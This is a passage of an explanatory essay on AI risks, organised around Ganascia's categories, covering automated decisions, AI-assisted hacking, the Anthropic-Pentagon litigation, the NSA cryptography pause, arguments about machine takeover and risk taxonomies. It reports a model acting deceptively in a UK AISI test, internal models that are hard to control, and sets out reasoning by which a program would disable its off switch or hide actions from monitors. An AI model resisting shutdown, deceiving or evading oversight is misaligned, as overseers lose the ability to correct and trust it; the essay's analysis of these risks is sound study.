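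Automated decisions about individuals affect freedom in a different way. Before 2020 the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly by using software that scored families for risk, and many of them could not find out why for years. In the United States, Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday after more than 100 employers that used its screening tools turned him down. In May 2025 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, let the age-discrimination part of the case go ahead on behalf of other applicants over 40. Workday denies that its software discriminates, and the ruling did not decide whether it does.

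Pettit's definition fits such cases better than Berlin's. An applicant who cannot learn the reason for a decision, or challenge it, is at the mercy of whoever runs the software, even if most of its decisions are fair. Berlin's definition covers only part of the complaint, since an employer who rejects an applicant hasn't confined anyone.

### Crime, hacking and weapons

Criminals use AI to produce material for scams, fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images of real people. Bengio and colleagues say these harms are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. So nobody can say with much confidence how much additional crime has resulted from AI.

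The evidence on hacking is more specific. In September 2025 a group used Anthropic's model Claude to attack about thirty organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic believes the group worked for the Chinese state and estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. Axios reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in August 2026 that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. They were particularly worried that hospitals and water plants would face far more attackers, because AI makes sophisticated hacking cheap. Some of these companies sell cyber defences and could benefit from the alarm, but they also know better than most people what the models can do.

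In Ukraine both sides have flown drones that can finish an attack by themselves after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that they react faster and keep soldiers out of danger. Critics doubt that the weapons can reliably tell a combatant from a civilian. They also argue that these weapons threaten freedom, because a government that wanted to fire on a crowd would need only a few drone operators rather than many willing soldiers.

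### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, involved both surveillance and autonomous weapons. Lin, the judge in the Workday case, set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two bans.

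Anthropic defended its limit on surveillance mostly on grounds of freedom and its limit on weapons mostly on grounds of safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would protect too little. The company defended the weapons limit mainly by arguing that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could be grave.

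At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that the department's other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic three days to drop its restrictions on Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger national security, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology.

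Hegseth had a point, since voters can remove a government that fights a war badly or spies on them, but not Anthropic's management. But this argument works best when the public knows what the military is doing, and much surveillance is secret.

Hegseth applied the label under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the results conflict. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising the government, and that it had given the company no fair chance to respond beforehand. Lin doubted that officials really feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic's products as essential to national security days before he called the company a danger, and the Pentagon kept negotiating a contract with it afterwards.

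On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority accepted that overly restricted models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that both rulings can stand because the laws differ. The law in Lin's case concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the company's motive.

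The judges also disagreed about whether Anthropic could enforce its terms. Lin found that the company had no access to Claude once the military had installed it, and no technical means of enforcing the contract. Katsas wrote that Anthropic could enforce its terms through training, so that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. These views are partly compatible, since a company that cannot alter an installed model can still shape the next version. Anthropic and the Pentagon both worried about unreliable weapons, Anthropic because they might kill the wrong people and the Pentagon because they might not fire.

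Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. In her view, a contractor would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat. Politics may explain some of the disagreement. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* points out that Trump appointed both judges in the majority and Joe Biden appointed Lin. But Henderson is also a Republican appointee.

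On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

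Nobody in the litigation established that the Pentagon had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, so by Berlin's definition ordinary citizens have so far lost no freedom in the dispute. By Pettit's definition there was already a problem before the dispute began, because Americans were protected from this kind of surveillance partly by a contract clause. That protection depended on one company's conscience, which made it a little like the restraint of the kindly master. Anthropic could not see whether the military obeyed the clause, and the other suppliers had apparently not asked for one.

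### The request to pause cryptography research

The National Security Agency's job is to protect American government communications and to break other people's, which makes it both a protector and a potential threat. In 2026 AI made these two roles harder to reconcile. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that in July researchers using Claude found a serious weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and a better attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

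Later work was more worrying. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they had not broken the encryption that protects the internet but plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, but VandeHei could not tell whether all of them did. Reuters' *La NSA américaine envisage d'imposer des restrictions aux travaux de cryptographie* cites two anonymous sources who say that all three paused at the NSA's request. They add that the agency is considering rules under which researchers would need security clearances for sensitive work and the NSA would be the first to learn of any significant discovery. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding.

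Security is a good reason for the pause. Officials fear that China could steal the research, and a method for breaking encryption would endanger bank customers as much as soldiers. The NSA has warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data, hoping to read it later, according to WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. Along with two other agencies, it judged that AI did not yet pose an immediate and widespread threat, and urged organisations to adopt new encryption designed to resist quantum computers. OpenAI and Anthropic say their discoveries do not affect those new standards.

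But if the NSA hears of every weakness first, it could read messages their senders believe are private until somebody fixes the flaw. None of this reporting suggests that the agency plans to do so, but its history is a reason to ask whether it would. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 indicated that the NSA had pushed a flawed random number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, into an official American standard. Anyone who knew the secret behind the flaw could predict the generator's output and break encryption that relied on it. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman who tried in 2015 to stop the NSA from influencing such standards, thinks AI will inevitably find more backdoors, according to Freedom Bunker's *It’s About Keeping It From You* (2026), but he hasn't shown that more exist. And an agency that wanted to keep reading messages through old weaknesses would have little reason to tell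 the public to replace the old encryption quickly.

Secrecy makes the agency's motives hard to judge. According to VandeHei, the government and the companies discussed the problem privately for months, and the NSA examines and sometimes delays unreleased models much more than the public knows. This power may well make people safer, but the people it affects cannot contest it because they don't know when the agency uses it.

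### Should freedom and security share a category?

The best reason to treat freedom and security as one risk is that both concern the power of one person or institution over another. Police with a watch list, a company that screens job applicants, a fraudster with a cloned voice and an officer in charge of armed drones can all do things to people who can't easily stop them. Pettit's definition of freedom applies to the fraudster as well as the police, because someone at a criminal's mercy is also subject to arbitrary power. By this definition, personal safety is almost the same as freedom from domination.

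This also explains why measures that improve security can damage freedom, and vice versa. People accept a state with power over them partly because it protects them from each other. AI makes the state better at watching and criminals better at attacking, so it changes both sides of that bargain. A study of face search therefore needs to treat it as a matter of both privacy and crime prevention, so that it considers both the thousand innocent people and the reason the police want the technology.

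Still, freedom and security are separate risks. We can infer almost nothing about the likelihood of mass surveillance from the likelihood that a pensioner loses money to a voice clone. Reducing this kind of fraud may even make mass surveillance more likely, if banks and police do it by monitoring more calls. A single score for both risks would hide that trade-off.

Some harms also don't fit the idea of power well. Automation bias can weaken people's judgement without anybody gaining control over them. A drone that hits the wrong house because of a software fault causes harm that nobody chose. National security concerns a whole country, and a government can increase it while making some of its citizens less safe. Power held by machines, with no person in charge, belongs to the third category, the overtaking of humanity.

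### Is vigilance about privacy enough?

Ganascia made the cautious claim that the loss of freedom is not inevitable. Vigilance helps against surveillance. An agency cannot search records that nobody collected, and the Pentagon dispute became public partly because a company objected.

But privacy covers only part of the category. The face search wrongly flags a thousand people who had not been careless with their data and had only walked through a station. Job applicants whom software screens out gave employers their details willingly, but they lack an explanation and a way to appeal. A chatbot needs little private information to be persuasive. Guarding privacy makes some frauds harder, but it doesn't stop autonomous weapons or protect hospitals from hackers.

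The editorial at the front of the same 2018 issue of The UNESCO Courier took a broader view. It mentioned lethal autonomous weapons and racial prejudice in face recognition as well as intrusive data collection, and called for an international regulatory instrument. It recognised that people need some means of acting on what their vigilance reveals, which Ganascia's answer leaves out. Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon in two courts because it had lawyers, money and the government's demands in writing. A traveller stopped because of a false match usually has none of these, and may never learn that a computer was involved.

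## Could machines overtake humanity?

In Ganascia's third category, the overtaking of humanity, no person is in charge, whereas people still run the agencies and companies that use AI to watch, screen or attack others. He rejected this fear outright. Whether he was right to do so depends partly on which outcome he meant, because machines could surpass people in ability, replace them, rule them or cause their extinction, and none of these leads automatically to the next.

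### Being surpassed, replaced, ruled or killed

Machines surpassed people at chess in the 1990s without gaining control over them. People still play chess, set its rules and turn the computers off afterwards. Alan Turing imagined something similar for intelligence in general. In a 1951 passage that appears in Wilks (2019), *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, he supposed that people might keep thinking machines subservient by cutting their power at strategic moments, but he thought that we should still, as a species, "feel greatly humbled".

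Machines could also replace people without ruling them. A landlord can leave all the work of finding tenants, collecting rent and arranging repairs to an agent and still have the power to dismiss the agent. If AI did all of humanity's work, people might keep similar power over it, or they might gradually lose their influence as the economy stopped needing them.

People ruled by machines would still be alive, and a machine that profited from their labour would have a reason to keep them that way. But a machine could also cause human extinction without ruling anyone. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) repeats an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which somebody asks a machine to stop the oceans turning acidic. The machine develops a catalyst that works, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and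 people slowly suffocate. Even a narrow system, one that isn't better than people at most things, could be dangerous enough if it controlled something as critical as military decisions.

Only some of these outcomes are existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Permanent rule by machines would probably qualify, but machines becoming better than humans at mathematics would not.

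### Ganascia's argument from moral autonomy

Ganascia argued that machines lack moral autonomy, a will of their own, so they stay bound to the objectives people give them and pose no existential threat. The French word for "bound" in Le Courrier de l’UNESCO is *asservies*, which can mean "enslaved", but *asservissement* is also the engineering term for feedback control, which is how a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees.

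Others have defended similar views in more detail. According to *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey written to rebut doubts about AI risk, the roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks people confuse real advances in one aspect of AI with the enormous task of building "sentient volitional intelligence". *The Selfish Machine* discusses another argument, which holds that animals got their appetite for dominance from natural selection. Nobody has bred AI that way, the argument goes, so anyone who expects a machine to want power is treating it as an animal.

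The most philosophical version of the objection draws on John Haugeland, who held that a thing must "give a damn" before it can really pursue a goal. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, considers the claim that only a creature with a body and a place in a social world can give a damn. He thinks this should shift our views but isn't decisive, because future systems might give a damn, and systems that don't might still pursue goals in a sense that is enough to make them dangerous.

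Ganascia may well be right that machines have no will, but his next step relies on an ambiguous phrase, "the objectives we have given them", which can mean either what people had in mind or what they actually specified. Russell's ocean machine stays bound to the objective that somebody specified, and everybody suffocates as a result. If Ganascia meant what people had in mind, he was assuming that machines always do what we mean, which is the point in dispute.

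Moral autonomy matters for blame, since a court can punish a driver but not a runaway lorry. But the lorry is still dangerous to the people in its path.

### How a machine without a will could do harm

The main reply to Ganascia is older than his article. It comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and it goes roughly like this:

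1. People can build machines that are better than they are at most intellectual work, including the design of machines.
2. A machine's intelligence does not determine its goal, so a very capable machine could have almost any goal.
3. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, so the goal may differ from what they meant.
4. Resources and continued operation help to achieve most goals.
5. People may be unable to stop a machine that is much more capable than they are.
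6. A machine could therefore take what people need to live, or stop them switching it off, without any malice or will of its own.

Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion. He argued that if a machine can outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, it can also design a better machine, which can design a better one still. He welcomed the prospect, and Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began by claiming that "the survival of man" depended on building such a machine early. He said it would be the last invention people need ever make, but only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The philosopher Luciano Floridi quotes the passage in *Should we be afraid of AI?* and calls true AI "utterly implausible". He would rather people worried about the technology's actual problems.

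Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the claim about intelligence and goals the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A machine could be very good at all of these and still aim only to count the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. We might call him irrational, but he could still be a brilliant planner.

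The story of King Midas illustrates the difficulty of specifying goals. He asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and then his food turned to gold too. Vold and Harris give a modern example from a textbook. If engineers score a robot vacuum cleaner by how much dirt it picks up, its best policy is to dump the dirt on the floor and pick it up again.

Omohundro studied what follows from having any goal. He argued that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless people designed it very carefully (Omohundro, 2008). In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) argues that a robot can't play chess when it is off, so a robot whose goal is to play good chess should keep people from turning it off. He says that his nine-year-old nephew understands this easily, but that adults have stood up red-faced in his lectures to deny it.

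Some made-up numbers show why the argument doesn't need a survival instinct. Suppose a program has a 90% chance of finishing its task if it keeps running, no chance if somebody switches it off, and a 20% chance that somebody will. If it leaves the switch alone, its chance of finishing is

0.8 × 0.9 = 72%.

Suppose a program can disable its off switch, but the time this takes lowers its chance of finishing from 90% to 85%. If it picks whichever action makes success most likely, it will disable the switch, even though staying on is not part of its goal. The designers can prevent this by subtracting more than 13 points for tampering with the switch, but only if they think of it beforehand and can describe every kind of tampering. Omohundro calls these drives tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

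### Where the reply is open to dispute

People dispute nearly every premise. On the intelligence explosion, Vold and Harris report that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggested problems may get exponentially harder as minds get better, so that every intelligence runs into a "wall of complexity". The philosopher David Chalmers listed other obstacles, such as diminishing returns or a shortage of resources. Good (1962) had already remarked that a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement, though he thought people could avoid this problem by letting the machine improve itself, for example by growing larger. Vold and Harris consider an explosion possible but not inevitable. More recent versions of the argument don't depend on one, because people have strong incentives to keep improving AI themselves.

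The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues that a superintelligence would be better than we are at moral thinking and would therefore be benevolent. Bostrom answers that a machine could understand morality without acting on it. This is persuasive, but the orthogonality thesis behind it concerns only what is possible in principle. Engineers train today's models on human writing and then reward them for behaving well, rather than picking minds at random from all the possible ones. Bales mentions a view that language models make it easier to give a system desirable goals.

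The claim about resources also has limits. Bostrom considers a machine whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. It might carry on working after the 32nd, because it can never be quite certain that it has made them properly. Say it is 99% sure, and each inspection halves the remaining doubt. The first inspection adds half a percentage point to its confidence, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and the fourth a sixteenth. The gain never reaches zero, so if the machine gives up nothing by inspecting, it will go on for ever, and collect resources to do it with. But if each inspection uses resources that it values as much as a tenth of a point of confidence, it stops after the third. The unlimited demand for resources therefore depends on assuming that the machine gives up almost nothing by using them, as might be the case if it had no rivals and extremely advanced technology. Bostrom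 acknowledges that competition between equally powerful machines would complicate the analysis in ways that nobody fully understood.

Vold and Harris set out the argument in premises and conclude that people *could* build a system that threatens humanity, not that they will. They say the argument lacks compelling examples, doubt that the tricks of robot vacuum cleaners tell us much about more intelligent systems, and point out that in the usual scenarios AI kills people indirectly, as a side effect of wrecking their habitat. They call the risk very low but give no calculation, and earlier in the chapter they say that they do not aim to assign probabilities. They were writing in 2021, when they could still describe AI's abilities as confined to particular domains.

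Showing a possibility is nevertheless enough to answer Ganascia, because he didn't call the threat unlikely. He said that there was none.

### If AI gains power, do people lose it?

Bales argues that people need not lose power even if machines seek and gain it. He distinguishes power-to, the ability to do things, from power-over, the ability to make others do things. A researcher who cures cancer and gets rich gains power-to, as do the patients, and nobody loses anything. Omohundro and Bostrom's arguments suggest that machines would seek power-to, because it helps with most goals. Concluding directly from this that humanity would be disempowered confuses power-to with power-over.

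Bales then looks for better arguments and distinguishes three kinds of loss that people could suffer. Domination means being subject to illegitimate power. Incapacitation means losing the ability to build a decent life by finding food, shelter and friends. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its say in where civilisation goes. In one of his scenarios, people keep the Earth and live well on it while machines settle the rest of the galaxy. Humanity would be largely disenfranchised, but many people might not notice.

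A machine might seek power over people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Bales points out that this requires abilities in a middle range, because a weak machine couldn't control people, and a strong enough one wouldn't need their labour and would face little threat from them. Machines may pass through this range as they improve, or skip it. Even within the range, trade might serve a machine better than force, as it often does for countries, because people would fight back and might have AI of their own to help them.

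Bales also describes a limit to this comfort. A machine that needs nothing from people and is not threatened by them may still need the land, energy and materials they live on. Whether it would take enough to ruin them depends mostly on what he calls the scope of its goals. A program designed to give advice on one stock trade within the next minute needs very little, while one designed to make as much money as possible, forever, might always need more.

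Bales ends with a list of ten claims that matter to the case for radical disempowerment, including that some systems will have goals of this unlimited kind, that people will voluntarily hand them a lot of power, and that force will work better than cooperation. A simple calculation shows how quickly confidence should fall as an argument relies on more claims. If each claim were 80% likely and independent of the others, the chance of all ten being true would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. This is not a serious estimate of the risk, because the claims needn't all be true for disaster to follow, as Bales says, and some of them are correlated. For example, people will hand more power to machines that are more capable.

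Some sceptics go further and say that a failure at any point in the chain would prevent the catastrophe. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that AI already does harm and that the danger grows as it gets more capable. This reply is weak because a present harm such as fraud does not depend on a chain of ten assumptions and would not end humanity. A better reply is that more than one chain could lead to catastrophe. Bales regards the matter as unsettled but leans towards scepticism.

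### The evidence of 2026

Ganascia wrote in 2018 that computers were "proving, or helping to prove, mathematical theorems". They now solve problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. It proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which the company denies having seen. In December Anthropic posted a five-page solution to the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. One of its internal models found the argument, according to Matemáticas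 y sus fronteras' *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026).

These results are very strong evidence that machines can surpass people at work once considered the height of human intelligence. They also support the conjecture on which AI began, that a computer could reproduce even scientific discovery. They are much weaker evidence that machines could rule. A computer can check a proof, so developers can let a model try millions of times and reward the attempts that succeed, but no program can check whether a plan for governing a country is good. The 10,000 agents show that AI systems can coordinate on a large scale, which Bales thinks they would have to do to seize power, but these agents were working on a task that people had set.

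Some evidence also comes from how models behave. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that in a July test, with cyber safeguards off, an Anthropic model acted deceptively and in ways that could have harmed a real software project, though no harm resulted. In replays, the model did not attack less often when told that its target was a real, uninvolved person, although when researchers asked it separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful.

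Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many staff at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and have found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

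It is difficult to know how much weight to give the employees' fear, because only they have seen the tests. The fear is probably sincere, since a reputation for dangerously powerful models can be good publicity, but a company earns nothing from customers on models it can't release. However, "hard to control" could describe a model that ignores instructions and breaks out of its test environment to finish a task, or one that schemes to stay in operation for years. Only the second would be much like the machines in Bostrom's argument.

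### AI as normal technology

The best-known opposing view comes from two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they described AI as "normal technology", important in the way that electricity and the internet are. They argued that AI is a tool people can and should keep control of, and that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They considered the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent.

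Their main argument is that the invention of AI methods, the development of products and the adoption of those products each have their own speed limit. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and feedback, but it took more than two decades, because mistakes on the road can kill people. Factories took nearly forty years to benefit much from electricity, since owners first had to rebuild them around production lines. Organisations are also slow to trust new software where mistakes could do serious harm, often with good reason. A widely used American tool for predicting sepsis, which relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

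If AI spreads this slowly, people have time to notice problems and fix them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI. Their argument is a good answer to stories in which a machine takes over the world in a week, and businesses' slow uptake of AI so far supports it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is less convincing about what happens inside the laboratories. They say that the risks arise mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it, so the speed of invention matters little. But the employees in the Axios report are worried about models that nobody outside the laboratories has used. A hospital can take ten years to adopt a model, but that delay won't help if the model is already dangerous on its developer's own computers.

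The two sides have moved closer together. Kapoor (2025) wrote *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* with the *AI 2027* forecasters, whose scenario has superintelligence arriving within a few years. They agreed that alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend, was unsolved, and that AI should not control critical systems on its own.

In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, with Rishi Bommasani, published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They now call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, though they don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They still hold that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended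 ones, which would explain how a system can settle the Navier–Stokes problem and still be far from able to run a ministry. They think the most neglected defence is resilience, a society's ability to absorb shocks and recover. Building resilience is good advice on almost any view of AI, but it is of little use against human extinction.

### When might machines surpass people?

Forecasts range from a year or two to decades. Anthropic's chief, Dario Amodei, estimates that "powerful AI" is one or two years away, according to Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was most of a decade away or more, but wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his forecast. The researcher Ege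 Erdil, in a debate Patel published the same month, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

Forecasts differ partly because their definitions differ. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a forecasting site where people gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the site defined parity by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, and passing exams is much easier than doing all the work in an economy.

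The record of such forecasts doesn't clearly favour either side. Ganascia writes that the economist Herbert Simon predicted in 1958 that a machine would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965 a ten-year-old child beat a computer. Simon's forecast was almost three decades too early, which is a warning to anybody who expects superintelligence by 2030, but a machine did eventually beat the world champion.

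These forecasts are all about machines surpassing people, and none gives a date for machines ruling or killing people. Someone could accept Amodei's estimate and still agree with Bales that most of the argument for a takeover is speculative.

### What remains of Ganascia's reassurance

The UNESCO Courier introduced Ganascia's article by asking whether machines were likely to become smarter than humans, and said his answer was no and the idea was a myth from science fiction. This part has aged worst. It was already hard to reconcile with his own statement that machines exceeded our faculties in most fields, and after the proofs of 2026 nobody can call the idea a myth in mathematics. Whether machines will surpass people at everything is still open, but serious people now disagree mainly about when.

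His claim that machines remain bound to the objectives we give them has also weakened. Models may follow the wording of their instructions, but they sometimes pursue a task by means that their users would have forbidden. He acknowledged that machines can "confuse and mislead us", but he treated this as a nuisance within a relationship that people controlled.

No experiment has refuted his claim that machines have no will of their own. A philosopher who thinks that a will requires consciousness or a body can accept every result described here and still agree with him. But a machine can do damage without a will, so the claim can't guarantee safety as he needed it to.

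Ganascia's conclusion that machines pose no existential threat is therefore unsupported, though it could still be true. No AI system has ruled a country or held on to power against serious human opposition, and the argument that one will eventually do so still depends on guesses about the goals of machines that don't exist yet. Ganascia could have defended the view that extinction is unlikely, but he claimed that it could not happen, and his argument from moral autonomy is too weak to show this.

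## How do other classifications sort the same concerns?

Ganascia roughly sorts AI risks by victim: the worker, the individual, or the species. Others have sorted much the same worries by how the harm happens, who is responsible, what causes it, when it arrives, or who has a legal duty to prevent it. The best choice depends on what the classification is for. If a criminal uses a cloned voice to steal a woman's savings, she mostly wants her money back, the engineer who built the voice software wants to know how the criminal got past its safeguards, and a prosecutor wants to know whom to charge.

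### How the harm happens

Bengio and colleagues divide risks by how the harm comes about. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. A malfunction is harm caused by a system doing something its makers and users did not intend. Systemic risks come from the wide use of AI across a society or economy, and they can arise even if every system works as intended and nobody means any harm.

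This division is useful because the pathways need different remedies. Suppose a bank customer loses $5,000. If a fraudster used AI to imitate her voice, that is misuse, and better identity checks might have stopped it. If the bank's AI agent sent the money to the wrong account, that is a malfunction, and the bank should have tested the agent more. Ganascia's list puts both cases under security. Neither remedy would help a junior copywriter who can't find work because AI writes good copy.

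Bengio and colleagues classify scams and other criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons as misuse. They classify unreliability and loss of control as malfunctions, and effects on the labour market and on human autonomy as systemic risks. Ganascia's fear about work therefore falls under a single category, systemic risks. His second category, freedom and security, is divided, with crime under misuse and much of the loss of autonomy under systemic risks.

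The overtaking of humanity also falls under more than one category. Bengio and colleagues classify active loss of control as a malfunction, in which AI systems undermine the people overseeing them, for example by hiding what they are doing or disabling a monitor. In passive loss of control, people rely on AI so heavily for important decisions that they can no longer exercise control, even though no system has resisted them. Bengio and colleagues discuss similar scenarios under human autonomy, which they classify as a systemic risk.

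The other classifications acknowledge that their categories overlap and leave things out. Manipulation is listed under misuse, for instance, but a developer who optimises a companion chatbot to keep people talking can make them dependent on it without anybody wanting that.

The 2026 edition also covers less than the 2025 edition. It deals only with "emerging risks" at the frontier of general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many different tasks, and drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues leave these to other bodies, such as a United Nations scientific panel. Intrusion into private life, the one danger Ganascia told people to watch for, is therefore mostly outside the best-known international survey of AI risks, though the narrower scope doesn't mean the danger has shrunk.

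### Who is responsible

The computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell divide harms by accountability in *TASRA*. They cover only harm to whole societies, though harm to individuals counts once it is widespread enough. Their decision tree has five yes-or-no questions, and the first "no" settles the type:

1. Is one group, such as a company, an army or a social movement, mainly accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is a case of *diffusion of responsibility*.
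2. Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, it is *bigger than expected*.
3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, it is *worse than expected*.
4. Did they intend it to harm anyone? If not, it is *wilful indifference*.
5. Were they mainly acting for a state? If not, it is *criminal weaponisation*, and if so, *state weaponisation*.

The method comes from safety engineers, who start with an accident they want to avoid and repeatedly divide the conditions that could lead to it. Because each question has only two answers, every harm fits into a category. Critch and Russell admit that complete coverage alone is of little use, since sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also achieve it. They chose to sort by accountability because it is relevant to where to look for new risks and which policies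 might prevent them.

They illustrate most of the types with invented stories. In one, a free chatbot that gives advice about stress becomes far more popular than its makers expected. It tells whole groups of friends to get some distance from what is bothering them, and they encourage each other to quit their jobs. This is an example of an effect that is bigger than expected. In another story, a technology giant builds an email assistant that learns from whether users send its suggestions. Nervous users send more of them, so the assistant learns to make people nervous about offending each other. This harm is worse than expected, because the company wanted to have a large but good effect on society.

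If the company found out and carried on because the feature was profitable, the same harm would count as wilful indifference. Distinguishing harms by what the company knew is sensible for a court or a regulator, but outsiders will often struggle to do it because they would need to see what managers wrote to each other before the launch.

Diffusion of responsibility covers harms for which no single party is responsible. The standard example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. Critch and Russell also imagine a "production web", in which companies adopt software that does managers' jobs, and those that keep human staff lose out to those that don't. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, until together they can run without people and start using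 up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need. This scenario begins with Ganascia's first fear, about work, and ends with his third, the overtaking of humanity, although no machine rebels and every company does what its competitors are doing.

Critch and Russell describe this type as a hedge in case the other five don't cover everything. The drawback is that it mixes very different events. A stock exchange can halt trading for an hour, but shutting down most of the world's industry for an hour would cause a disaster.

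Another weakness of the tree is that its questions concern the people who create a technology, not the people who use it. Critch and Russell discuss criminal weaponisation using the example of a delivery drone that somebody refits to carry explosives. But the drone's creators intended no harm, so a reader who followed the questions strictly would put it in a different category.

### What causes it and what it concerns

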